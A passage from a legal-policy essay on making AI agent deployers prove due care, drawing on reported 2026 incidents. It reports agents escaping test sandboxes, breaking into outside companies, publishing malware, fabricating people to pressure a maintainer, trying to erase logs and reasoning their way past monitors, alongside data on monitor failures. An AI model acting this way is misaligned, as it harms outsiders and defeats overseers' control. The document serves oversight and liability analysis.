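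OpenAI's staff and monitoring tools noticed parts of this well before the break-in. Around 26 May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and getting online without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert and responders traced it to the hacking test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the store, and the next day responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They shut it down, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws they had found. The tests resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July agents got online again through a flaw nobody had known about.

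The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that its own monitoring, which uses AI to sort through security alerts, found the intrusion. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* says that the agents' access ended on 13 July, about two and a half days after they got in.

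Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, which did not yet know that its agents were responsible, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems led to an investigation, and on 20 July the two companies linked OpenAI's agents to the breach.

OpenAI's monitoring produced the warnings, but the people who received them let the tests continue or restarted them too soon. If they had stopped the tests on 27 June, or kept them off after 5 July until they had checked every route to the internet, the break-in probably would not have happened. This is an inference, since a later test might have gone wrong in the same way, but OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Under German law, a parent who had seen this many warning signs could not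 have relied on having forbidden the behaviour.

Constraining the agents more tightly would have been more dependable than responding better. OpenAI had treated the store as a safe way to let agents install software without going online. It has since removed the store from that environment and added independent layers of network controls, so that agents would have to get past several to get out.

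The choice of tasks mattered too. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. If OpenAI had audited the tasks and removed the apparently impossible ones, its agents might have spent less time looking for a way out. A purchasing agent is in a similar position when no approved supplier can fill an order.

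OpenAI says its current monitoring, which covers the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It made this estimate after it knew what to look for, and its staff had received an alert two weeks before the break-in but let the test continue. OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts addresses that failure more directly. It expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

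Logging worked better than the response. Some models tried to erase or alter records of their actions, but none of the attempts OpenAI found changed the logs that its monitors read. Without those logs, reconstructing what thousands of automated actions had done would have been much harder.

### What Anthropic found in its old records

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day, although the earliest dated from April.

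Anthropic was the deployer, but another company, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The instructions also didn't limit where the models could look for the secret information they had to find.

In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional one it was supposed to attack, and got into a database with several hundred rows of the real company's data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry. The registry's own security system removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. In the third, an internal research model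 broke into a company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Nobody was monitoring these runs as they happened. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the organisations whose systems the models had entered, and neither had noticed anything. They might never have learned of the harm if Anthropic had not looked.

Even this search missed a fourth break-in, from January, that Anthropic found in August. In a later assessment, Anthropic reported that it had overlooked a set of records from runs with internet access. After finding the break-in, it scanned about 481 million records, had Claude examine 9.2 million of them more closely, and found nothing else as serious. Few deployers could afford a search on that scale, though most would have far fewer records to search.

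Checking the connection before the tests began would have been the simplest way to prevent all four break-ins. Anthropic believes they would not have happened if the environments had been sealed off as intended. Real-time monitoring could have shortened the break-ins, since each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. An audit could not have prevented the January break-in, but it might have prevented the later ones. All four happened in environments from the same partner, so a routine check of January's records could have revealed the open connection before April. This is an inference, but the speed of the July search suggests such a check was practical.

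Anthropic also had to correct its first explanation. In July it said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to model failures, because the models had seemed to believe that everything they attacked was part of the exercise. The later assessment concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that Anthropic had relied too much on what they had written about their beliefs. A court reading a deployer's logs could make the same mistake by relying too much on what a model wrote about its beliefs.

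### Running monitors on the same incidents

Anthropic tested whether two monitors built for other purposes would have caught the first three incidents. One, from its coding product, checks each action before it happens and can block it. The other reads the records afterwards and flags suspicious actions.

| Incident | Actions the live check would have blocked | Actions the later review would have flagged |
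|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, malicious software | 66% | About 1% |
| Opus 4.7, company database | 55% | About 50% of those during the attack |
| Internal model, company application | 7% | Some, because the model wrote that it had done harm |

A live check can stop an attack without blocking every action. In a small number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally left the real company alone after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried to get round the block with a similar action, which the check also blocked. In the coding product, three refusals in a row prompt the user to decide. An exception for legitimate work can easily cover harmful work that resembles it, which may be why the check did so badly on the third incident. Its instructions told it to allow hacking exercises, and the attack looked like one.

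The later review missed the malicious software for a different reason. The monitor is also an AI model, and Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to classify the whole environment as a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, the share of actions it flagged rose to about 50%. But in the third incident, the evidence of misbehavior was in the reasoning, and the monitor flagged nothing without it. Deployers would probably catch more by running the monitor both with and without the agent's reasoning.

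Anthropic has since built live monitors that it says reliably catch this behaviour, but it designed them with these incidents in mind, so they may do less well on a new kind of failure. An outside test in 2026 also found gaps in a leading lab's monitoring of its internal agents, and the lab has since widened the monitoring.

Replays also tested the effect of a clear prohibition. In reruns from points in the Opus 4.7 incident where the model had access to the real company, the model took some action against the company about 69% of the time. Adding evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced the figure to about 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. An instruction takes almost no effort to write, so a deployer has little excuse for leaving it out. But these replays concerned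 one model in one situation, and an instruction is a weaker constraint than a closed connection because it works only if the model follows it.

The choice of model can matter as much as the monitor. Anthropic built a simulated test in which the only solution lay outside the permitted limits, and an automated examiner tried to provoke bad behaviour. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. The rates are probably much lower in ordinary use, without an examiner provoking the model, but a deployer could use such comparisons to choose an agent.

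### An open connection at the UK institute

UK AISI, unlike Anthropic, had deliberately given its agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking test with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations, and Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it.

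The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July a general security monitor flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI had no monitor watching the tests live, and acknowledges that one could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in a secure environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but much of the credit for that belongs to these outsiders, who were cautious with the code.

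Limiting which sites the agents could reach would most plausibly have prevented the attack. AISI had considered open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. A deployer could easily make the same mistake, since replacing an agent's model may take only a settings change, while the agent's permissions stay the same.

In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported experiments on simulated copies of the original test. The researchers also built 100 varied scenarios that gave a model a hacking challenge and measured whether it would attack an unrelated party through that party's software. Mythos 5 often attacked even in scenarios where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. It also often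 gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though less prominently.

In Anthropic's replays of its own incident, stronger signs that the internet was real did not change Mythos 5's behaviour much, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A deployer should not assume that an agent will avoid harming outsiders just because it gives the right answers to questions about them.

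### Teams of agents

Many deployers will use several agents together and may want them to check one another's work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams in which one agent managed eight programmers, with all agents in a team running on the same model. The study used five Anthropic models and typically ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

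In one task, which used artificial records, agents working alone or in teams wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases, because a missed case is fatal, and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between the two targets. With the model Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for those written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most about 5 for the remaining two.

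Reviews by other agents did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. It made no reliable difference whether the programmers reviewed one another, the manager reviewed everyone or each programmer had a separate reviewer. A group chat helped with some models but not others.

Naming one programmer as safety lead raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points over an ordinary team, averaged across the models. The lead was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any part of it. A written safety specification from the manager raised the share by about 15 points, and the two together raised it by about 32. The combination was also the most reliable across models, since the lead alone had uneven results with two of them.

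The likely reason is that agents in a team kept to their own part of the work. They were less likely than single agents to test the finished program or to fix any problems they found. Differences in testing, discovery and repair statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. These differences accounted for much less in a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, where the gaps ranged from 3 to about 17 points. In a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead also helped where there was a clear gap.

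Srinivasan and colleagues found that tests of a single agent did not predict how a team of the same agents would behave. The experiments used models from only one company and tasks that forced a choice between safety and a business goal, so the size of the effects may not carry over to a purchasing team. But a court that extended the 1951 German rule on managers to software might clear a deployer of liability because it tested one agent carefully, and the finding counts against doing so.

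Human staff can leave the same kind of gap. The German parents whose toddler wandered into a horse trailer had each relied on the other to watch the child. One team at OpenAI noticed the agents' messages in May, but in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not realise how significant the messages were. The company now plans to specify in advance who can decide to pause or end a test when a model misbehaves.

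## What a due-care defence for deployers would have to require

A legislature that wants to give deployers a due-care defence could learn from what happened to the same defence for parents and employers. Nobody seems to have counted how often that defence succeeds, so the third column is based on reported cases and lawyers' descriptions of them.

| Defendant | Who proves what | How often the defence succeeds | How courts and defendants responded |
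|---|---|---|---|
| German parents | Victim: the child unlawfully did the harm. Parents: proper supervision | Often, once the child is about seven | Judges accept a believable account from the parent; some families buy cover for harm nobody owes |
| French parents | Victim: the child's act caused the harm. Parents: an outside event or the victim's own fault | Hardly ever since 1997 | Judges removed the supervision defence, and home insurers pay |
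| Japanese parents | Much as in Germany | Hardly ever before 2015; it can now succeed for ordinary play | Judges long found some failure of upbringing in nearly every case |
| German employers | Victim: the worker unlawfully did the harm on the job. Employer: careful selection and supervision | Sometimes | Owners offered proof about their managers; judges turned to contract and a duty to organise |
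| Swiss employers | Much as in Germany | Seldom where a safer design was available | Judges ask what would have prevented the accident |
| Japanese employers | Victim: the employee's fault on the job. Employer: careful appointment and supervision | Hardly ever | Judges consider care only when employer and worker split the bill |
| American employers, for harassment by supervisors | Victim: the harassment. Employer: reasonable care, and the victim's unreasonable failure to complain | Often, if the employer has a policy | Employers wrote policies, and many judges accepted them untested |

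In most of these systems, the defence ended up either too easy or nearly impossible to prove. The Swiss shaft-frame case came closest to a middle course, because the court identified a precaution that would have worked and that the manufacturer could afford. A defence for deployers needs proof of that kind, which a careful firm can provide but which is hard to fake.

### How an agent differs from a child or an employee

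In several ways, an agent is easier to supervise than a person. A deployer can put a copy of its agent through the same situation 200 times to see how often it repeats a mistake, which a haulier cannot do with a driver. The deployer's software can also log every site the agent visits and every command it runs, whereas the Ingolstadt judges had to decide whether they believed a father. A court should rely mainly on the agent's actions, because its written reasoning may not explain them faithfully, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's IMDA.

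A deployer can also change what an agent is able to do, for example by blocking its access to strangers' login pages, whereas it can only tell a clerk not to use strangers' passwords. A child's need for independence and an employee's claim to privacy limit how closely they may be watched, but these limits don't apply to a firm watching an agent.

Other differences make supervision harder. One mistake in a template can give all forty of a distributor's agents too much access, where a careless manager might give it to one clerk. Agents can finish a destructive task in seconds, before anyone reads an alert. A vendor can replace the underlying model overnight, leaving the deployer with test results for a different agent. A clerk who fears losing a job will probably be more careful after a reprimand, but an agent may repeat a mistake until someone changes its instructions, permissions or model.

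Rachum-Twaig, in *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?*, argues that AI's unpredictability leaves designers, operators and users about equally ignorant of the risk, and doubts that courts can work out the best level of care. That is a fair description of particular acts, since nobody at the distributor could have predicted that its agent would break into this warehouse. But the distributor could have known that an agent confined to twelve suppliers' websites would not do so, and a duty can be based on that kind of knowledge.

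### Six duties and their proof

The minimums below are suggestions, and no statute contains them. The small firm runs a single purchasing agent, as the distributor does, and the large firm runs thousands of agents.

| Duty | Minimum for a small firm | Minimum for a large firm | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and test the agent | A page on what could go wrong, and 20 trial runs of an order nobody can fill | Hundreds of runs for each kind of agent, alone and in teams, repeated after every model change | Dated results for the version that did the harm, including its failures |
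| Limit its permissions | A list of allowed sites, a spending cap and an account of its own | The same for every agent, with a central register and passwords that expire | The settings in force that day, and the result of an attempt to break them |
| Monitor it | An automatic block on forbidden actions, with alerts to a named person | A check before every high-impact action, and staff on call at all hours | What each alert concerned and what someone did about it |
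| Keep records | The vendor's full logs, for a year | Logs that neither agents nor staff can alter, until claims expire | The complete log of the incident and the weeks before it |
| Audit | An hour a month reading a sample of the agent's work | Audits by people outside the team, who plant faults to see whether the monitors catch them | What the audits found and what the firm changed |
| Stop it and report harm | One named person who can switch it off, and a public address for complaints | Automatic halts, regular drills, and on-call staff with authority to stop any agent | The times of the first alert, the halt and the notice to the victim |

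The duty to choose and test an agent follows the German employer's duty to choose workers with care and keep checking them after hiring. A deployer must also choose the agent's task. IMDA describes how Dayos, a Singapore software company, scored every type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests alone, such as password resets. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve, and it does not handle the riskiest 10%. The distributor could similarly let its agent reorder stock alone, require approval for a new supplier, and bar the agent from changing bank details.

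The trial runs should include awkward cases, such as a valve that no approved supplier lists. But if an agent breaks into a stranger's system in 5% of such cases, there is about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that it won't do so in any of 20 trials. With 200 trials, that chance is practically zero. A small firm that cannot run hundreds of trials therefore has to rely more on limiting what the agent can do.

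The shaft-frame case is the best legal model for permission limits. IMDA advises firms to prefer limits that software enforces over instructions that an agent may ignore. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the American agencies for technical standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and civilian cybersecurity (CISA), recommends a strict list of permitted network connections where possible. It also advises firms to assume that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. A settings page that lists twelve suppliers is therefore incomplete proof. The distributor should also show that someone told the agent to visit a site outside that list and that the filter stopped it.

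Firms can go much further than this. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company described in IMDA's framework, has an agent run its payroll. Before each monthly run, a director sets which employees' records the agent may use and the largest total it may pay. Secure hardware holds the salaries and bank details, which the agent never sees, and blocks any action outside the director's limits. A court might reasonably expect similar controls from a firm whose agent moves millions of dollars, though they would be excessive for buying valves.

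German law requires parents to supervise more closely as the danger grows, and the same principle suits the monitoring of agents. IMDA suggests that minor alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while serious ones should halt the agent until a person has assessed them. If that person is unreachable, the agent should not go ahead. This rule would matter for the engineering agent in Singapore that found a way round an absent manager, but only if the software enforced it.

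A person's approval is weak evidence of due care on its own. An employee who approves 400 requests in an hour has nine seconds for each. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals and how long they take, since very low figures suggest that reviewers are approving everything. A court should ask for these figures, although a low rejection rate can also mean that the agent is good. Planting a few requests that the reviewer should reject would help distinguish the two.

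The duty to keep records resembles the rule in the German case about the vaccinated hens, where the manufacturer had to prove it had taken care because only it could reconstruct what happened. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes making the log of a user's dealings with an agent the main evidence in court. In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to arrange a talk or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. A log would show whether the agent ever raised the sponsorship with him, and so at what point it went beyond the task he had given it.

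The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short. Anthropic didn't discover its January break-in until August, so under a six-month rule it could have deleted the evidence before anyone looked. But keeping logs longer creates a privacy problem. Rachum-Twaig would require firms to monitor a machine's behaviour without exposing the personal data of the people it deals with. This is easier with a record of commands than with a customer's emails.

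Audits correspond to the German duty to organise, which the owner of a business cannot delegate. In the British case about stale harassment training, the tribunal judged the training by how managers later behaved, and a court could treat audits the same way. If twelve monthly reports list no problems, the agent may have worked perfectly, or nobody may have read the logs. If the auditor had planted an order from an unapproved supplier in March and that month's report flagged it, the deployer would have much better evidence that someone was reading them.

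When an agent causes trouble, its deployer should have to keep acting on the problem, as the American rule requires of parents once they know of one. The person in charge needs to know in advance what to switch off. Saul (2026), who runs an Amazon Web Services team that responds to customers' security incidents, advises working out beforehand what a firm can isolate without breaking its live systems. Rachum-Twaig points out that a careless shutdown can itself be negligent. For example, stopping a purchasing agent halfway through an order might leave a supplier with goods that nobody will pay for.

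The public address for complaints costs little, but is easy to overlook. The warehouse may know about the break-in before the distributor does. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a channel through which affected outsiders can report incidents. A court should count a message sent to any obvious address at the firm as a complaint. Otherwise it would repeat the mistake of the American judges who ignored complaints because they went to the wrong managers.

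### What published guidance leaves out

IMDA's framework covers nearly all of these duties. More than 60 companies commented on its first version, and its examples come from working systems. But the framework mostly lists things firms should "consider" and sets few thresholds, so a court could not use it to decide whether the distributor had done enough. The framework is also mainly about the firm and the people who use its agents. IMDA accepts that some risk always remains and leaves the firm to decide whether that risk is tolerable, even though the warehouse bears part of it and has no say in the decision.

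The American agencies give outsiders more attention. Their ten practices include coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. All ten are voluntary (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). The agencies wrote them primarily for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they may also apply to deployers.

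Their definition of a "control incident" would also be too narrow for a liability rule. It covers significant actions that nobody told the agent to take and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, stated or unstated. The warehouse break-in counts, but it would not if a criminal had hijacked the agent with instructions hidden on a web page, because the definition treats an attacker's instructions as instructions. The misread delivery note that ruined a haulier's frozen food probably would not count either, since the agent broke no rule. Events like these can harm an outsider just as much, so the defence should require reasonable precautions against them too.

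More American guidance is planned, including a set of controls for securing agentic AI systems (NIST, 2026). According to the Technology Policy Institute (2026), the most common view in comments to NIST was that it should extend its existing frameworks to agents instead of building a new one. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the current administration's name for AI) leaves evidence collection and the division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users for future work, though a court deciding the warehouse's claim would need help with both.

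Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) assumes that incidents are inevitable and asks whether a firm can see what its AI is doing and contain it. It adds that this matters commercially, because a firm that cannot tell how far a problem has spread may have to shut everything down.

Rachum-Twaig's 2020 proposal is the closest to a due-care defence. Designers and operators would have to monitor their machines, build in an emergency stop and keep supporting and patching them. A firm would be presumed negligent if it failed to meet these duties. Meeting them would protect it from product liability, but it could still lose an ordinary negligence claim. The victim would have to prove that claim and could use the firm's monitoring records as evidence.

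That has an advantage over the German defence, because fulfilling three duties does not end the case. The warehouse could still argue that the distributor gave its agent far too much access. But Rachum-Twaig does not make limiting access one of the duties, and thinks that simply disabling a machine's unexpected behaviour defeats the purpose of AI. The incidents of 2026 suggest that it should be a duty, since tighter limits on what agents could reach would most plausibly have prevented nearly all of them. Such limits need not defeat the purpose of AI, because a purchasing agent confined to twelve websites can still compare prices and negotiate.

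### Choosing the terms

**Burden of proof.** The deployer should have to prove its own supervision, even though some careful firms will lose for lack of records. The lack of records is a serious objection to placing this burden on parents, who can hardly record what they tell their children, but logging is a normal part of running an agent. Deployers should also have the German and Japanese exception for harm that proper care would not have prevented. Without it, a firm that missed one monthly audit would pay for an accident that the audit could not have prevented. A deployer could show that the exception applies by replaying the incident with the missing precaution in place. Since a firm will present the replays that suit it, the outsider's expert needs access to the same agent and settings.

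The defence should require every deployer to meet a short checklist, with an open standard above it that becomes stricter as the harm an agent could do increases. The list would help small firms, which cannot afford a lawyer to guess what a judge will expect, but a list alone would soon go out of date and be easy to satisfy on paper. A small firm that proved it had met the list could receive Rachum-Twaig's treatment, under which the outsider must prove that the firm should have done more. A large firm would bear the burden of proof throughout, because it can afford to investigate its own agents. The law would have to measure size across the whole corporate group, or large companies would run their agents through small subsidiaries.

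**A vendor's assurances.** The distributor cannot inspect the model inside its agent, so it has to rely on someone who can. But if a certificate were enough for the defence, the law would recreate decentralised exoneration, with the vendor in the place of the estate manager. A deployer should be able to rely on a vendor for what only the vendor can test, provided that it has obtained the results and they cover the way it uses the agent. MSD, a pharmaceutical company described in IMDA's framework, by default stops agents built into vendors' products from acting outside those products, because their behaviour across several systems may be untested. IMDA also advises deployers to ask whether a vendor logs its agent's actions and, if it does not, to narrow the agent's task or look for an alternative. A vendor's assurance should not excuse the settings that the deployer chose. Where a deployer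 reasonably relied on a false assurance, an outsider harmed by the agent should have a claim against the vendor.

If there were warnings before an accident, the deployer should have to prove both that its original precautions were sound and that it responded adequately to the warnings. A useful concept here is NIST, NSA and CISA's "near-miss", an event that did not cause the harm in question but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of it, such as an agent trying a leaked password that happened not to work. A large firm may receive thousands of alerts a week, and one of them will always look obvious after an accident. A court should therefore ask what information the alert contained at the time and why someone dismissed it, and give weight to a reason written down before the accident. The law should also count any warning that the required monitoring would have produced, so that firms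 gain nothing by failing to monitor.

**Incidents that a firm reports itself.** Suppose a careless distributor finds the break-in in its logs, and the warehouse has a 30% chance of tracing it without help. Reporting costs the distributor $80,000 in compensation, while silence costs it an expected 0.3 × $80,000 = $24,000. The law should penalise silence rather than excuse firms that report, because excusing them would leave the warehouse to bear the loss. To make reporting the less expensive choice, the total bill after discovery would have to exceed $80,000 ÷ 0.3, or about $267,000, so the penalty on top of compensation would be at least $187,000. A firm that reports promptly should still pay compensation but avoid the penalty and any punitive damages. Its report should not count as an admission of poor supervision, although the warehouse should be able to see the logs behind it. Even then,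 a firm with too few assets to pay the penalty may prefer to keep quiet.

The hardest choice is who should bear the loss when an agent causes harm even though its deployer took full care. Making the deployer pay removes the extra incentive to monitor that a due-care defence provides, while excusing it leaves the loss with the warehouse and lets deployers run too many agents.

A fund could avoid much of this conflict if each deployer paid a levy equal to the harm that its kind of agent still causes under proper supervision. The fund would compensate outsiders whenever a deployer proved its care, and careless deployers would pay the damages themselves. In the earlier example of a $5 million loss, limits and monitoring cost $30,000 a year and left $20,000 of expected harm, so a careful firm would pay a $20,000 levy and $50,000 in total. A firm that used only limits would pay $80,000: $10,000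 for the limits, $20,000 for the levy and an expected $50,000 in damages. Monitoring would therefore save the firm $30,000, as it would under an ordinary due-care defence. The firm would still turn down a deployment worth only $40,000, as it would under strict liability.

The result holds even for the firm with $2.5 million of assets, which chose limits without a monitor under strict liability. With the levy, limits alone would cost it $55,000 and limits with monitoring would cost $50,000, so it would buy the monitor. The calculation assumes that courts recognise proper supervision and that outsiders can trace the agent. It also leaves out the cost of running the fund and of paying victims of careless firms that go bankrupt.

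Rachum-Twaig also points out that under a no-fault scheme it is hard to estimate the risk and to decide who should contribute, and that the manufacturer, operator and user may be in three different countries. Charging deployers settles who contributes, but a foreign deployer might pay no levy, and the first levies would be guesses. A legislature could start with agents that have open access to the internet and adjust the levy as claims arrive. Without such a fund or equivalent insurance, it would be hard to justify leaving the warehouse uncompensated, so proof of care should protect the distributor only from penalties, as the *Kolstad* rule protects American employers from punitive damages.

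### Two deployers under these rules

Hugging Face could easily prove that OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, and OpenAI would then have to prove that it had taken due care. OpenAI would do well on records, because its logs survived the agents' attempts to change them, and it disclosed the incident promptly once it knew whose agents were responsible. It would also have some argument on permissions, since it had cut the agents' direct access to the internet and had not known about the last flaw they used.

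OpenAI would most probably lose because of the warnings, since the tests resumed two days after its staff learned that agents had taken control of the internal software store. The American agencies' seventh practice is to verify and strengthen containment before restarting. OpenAI could try to show that it had done this, and a court would want to know exactly what its engineers checked in those two days. OpenAI could hardly argue that the break-in would have happened anyway, because the agents could not have entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July if the tests had not resumed.

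PocketOS is harder to judge because important facts about the agent's access are missing. If a customer who had booked through one of its clients lost money when the booking disappeared, and the law compensates that kind of loss, a court would look mainly at that access. If PocketOS knowingly gave a coding agent the power to delete live data, it would fail one of the basic duties. If the agent found a password that someone had left within its reach, PocketOS would probably fail too, because trying to break the agent's limits beforehand might have revealed the problem.

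PocketOS's defence might succeed if its cloud provider had described the access as narrower than it was, or had promised that backups would survive a deletion, and PocketOS had reasonably relied on this. The customer would then have to seek compensation from the provider or the fund. If nobody could establish which of these happened, PocketOS would have to pay, whereas under negligence the customer would get nothing.
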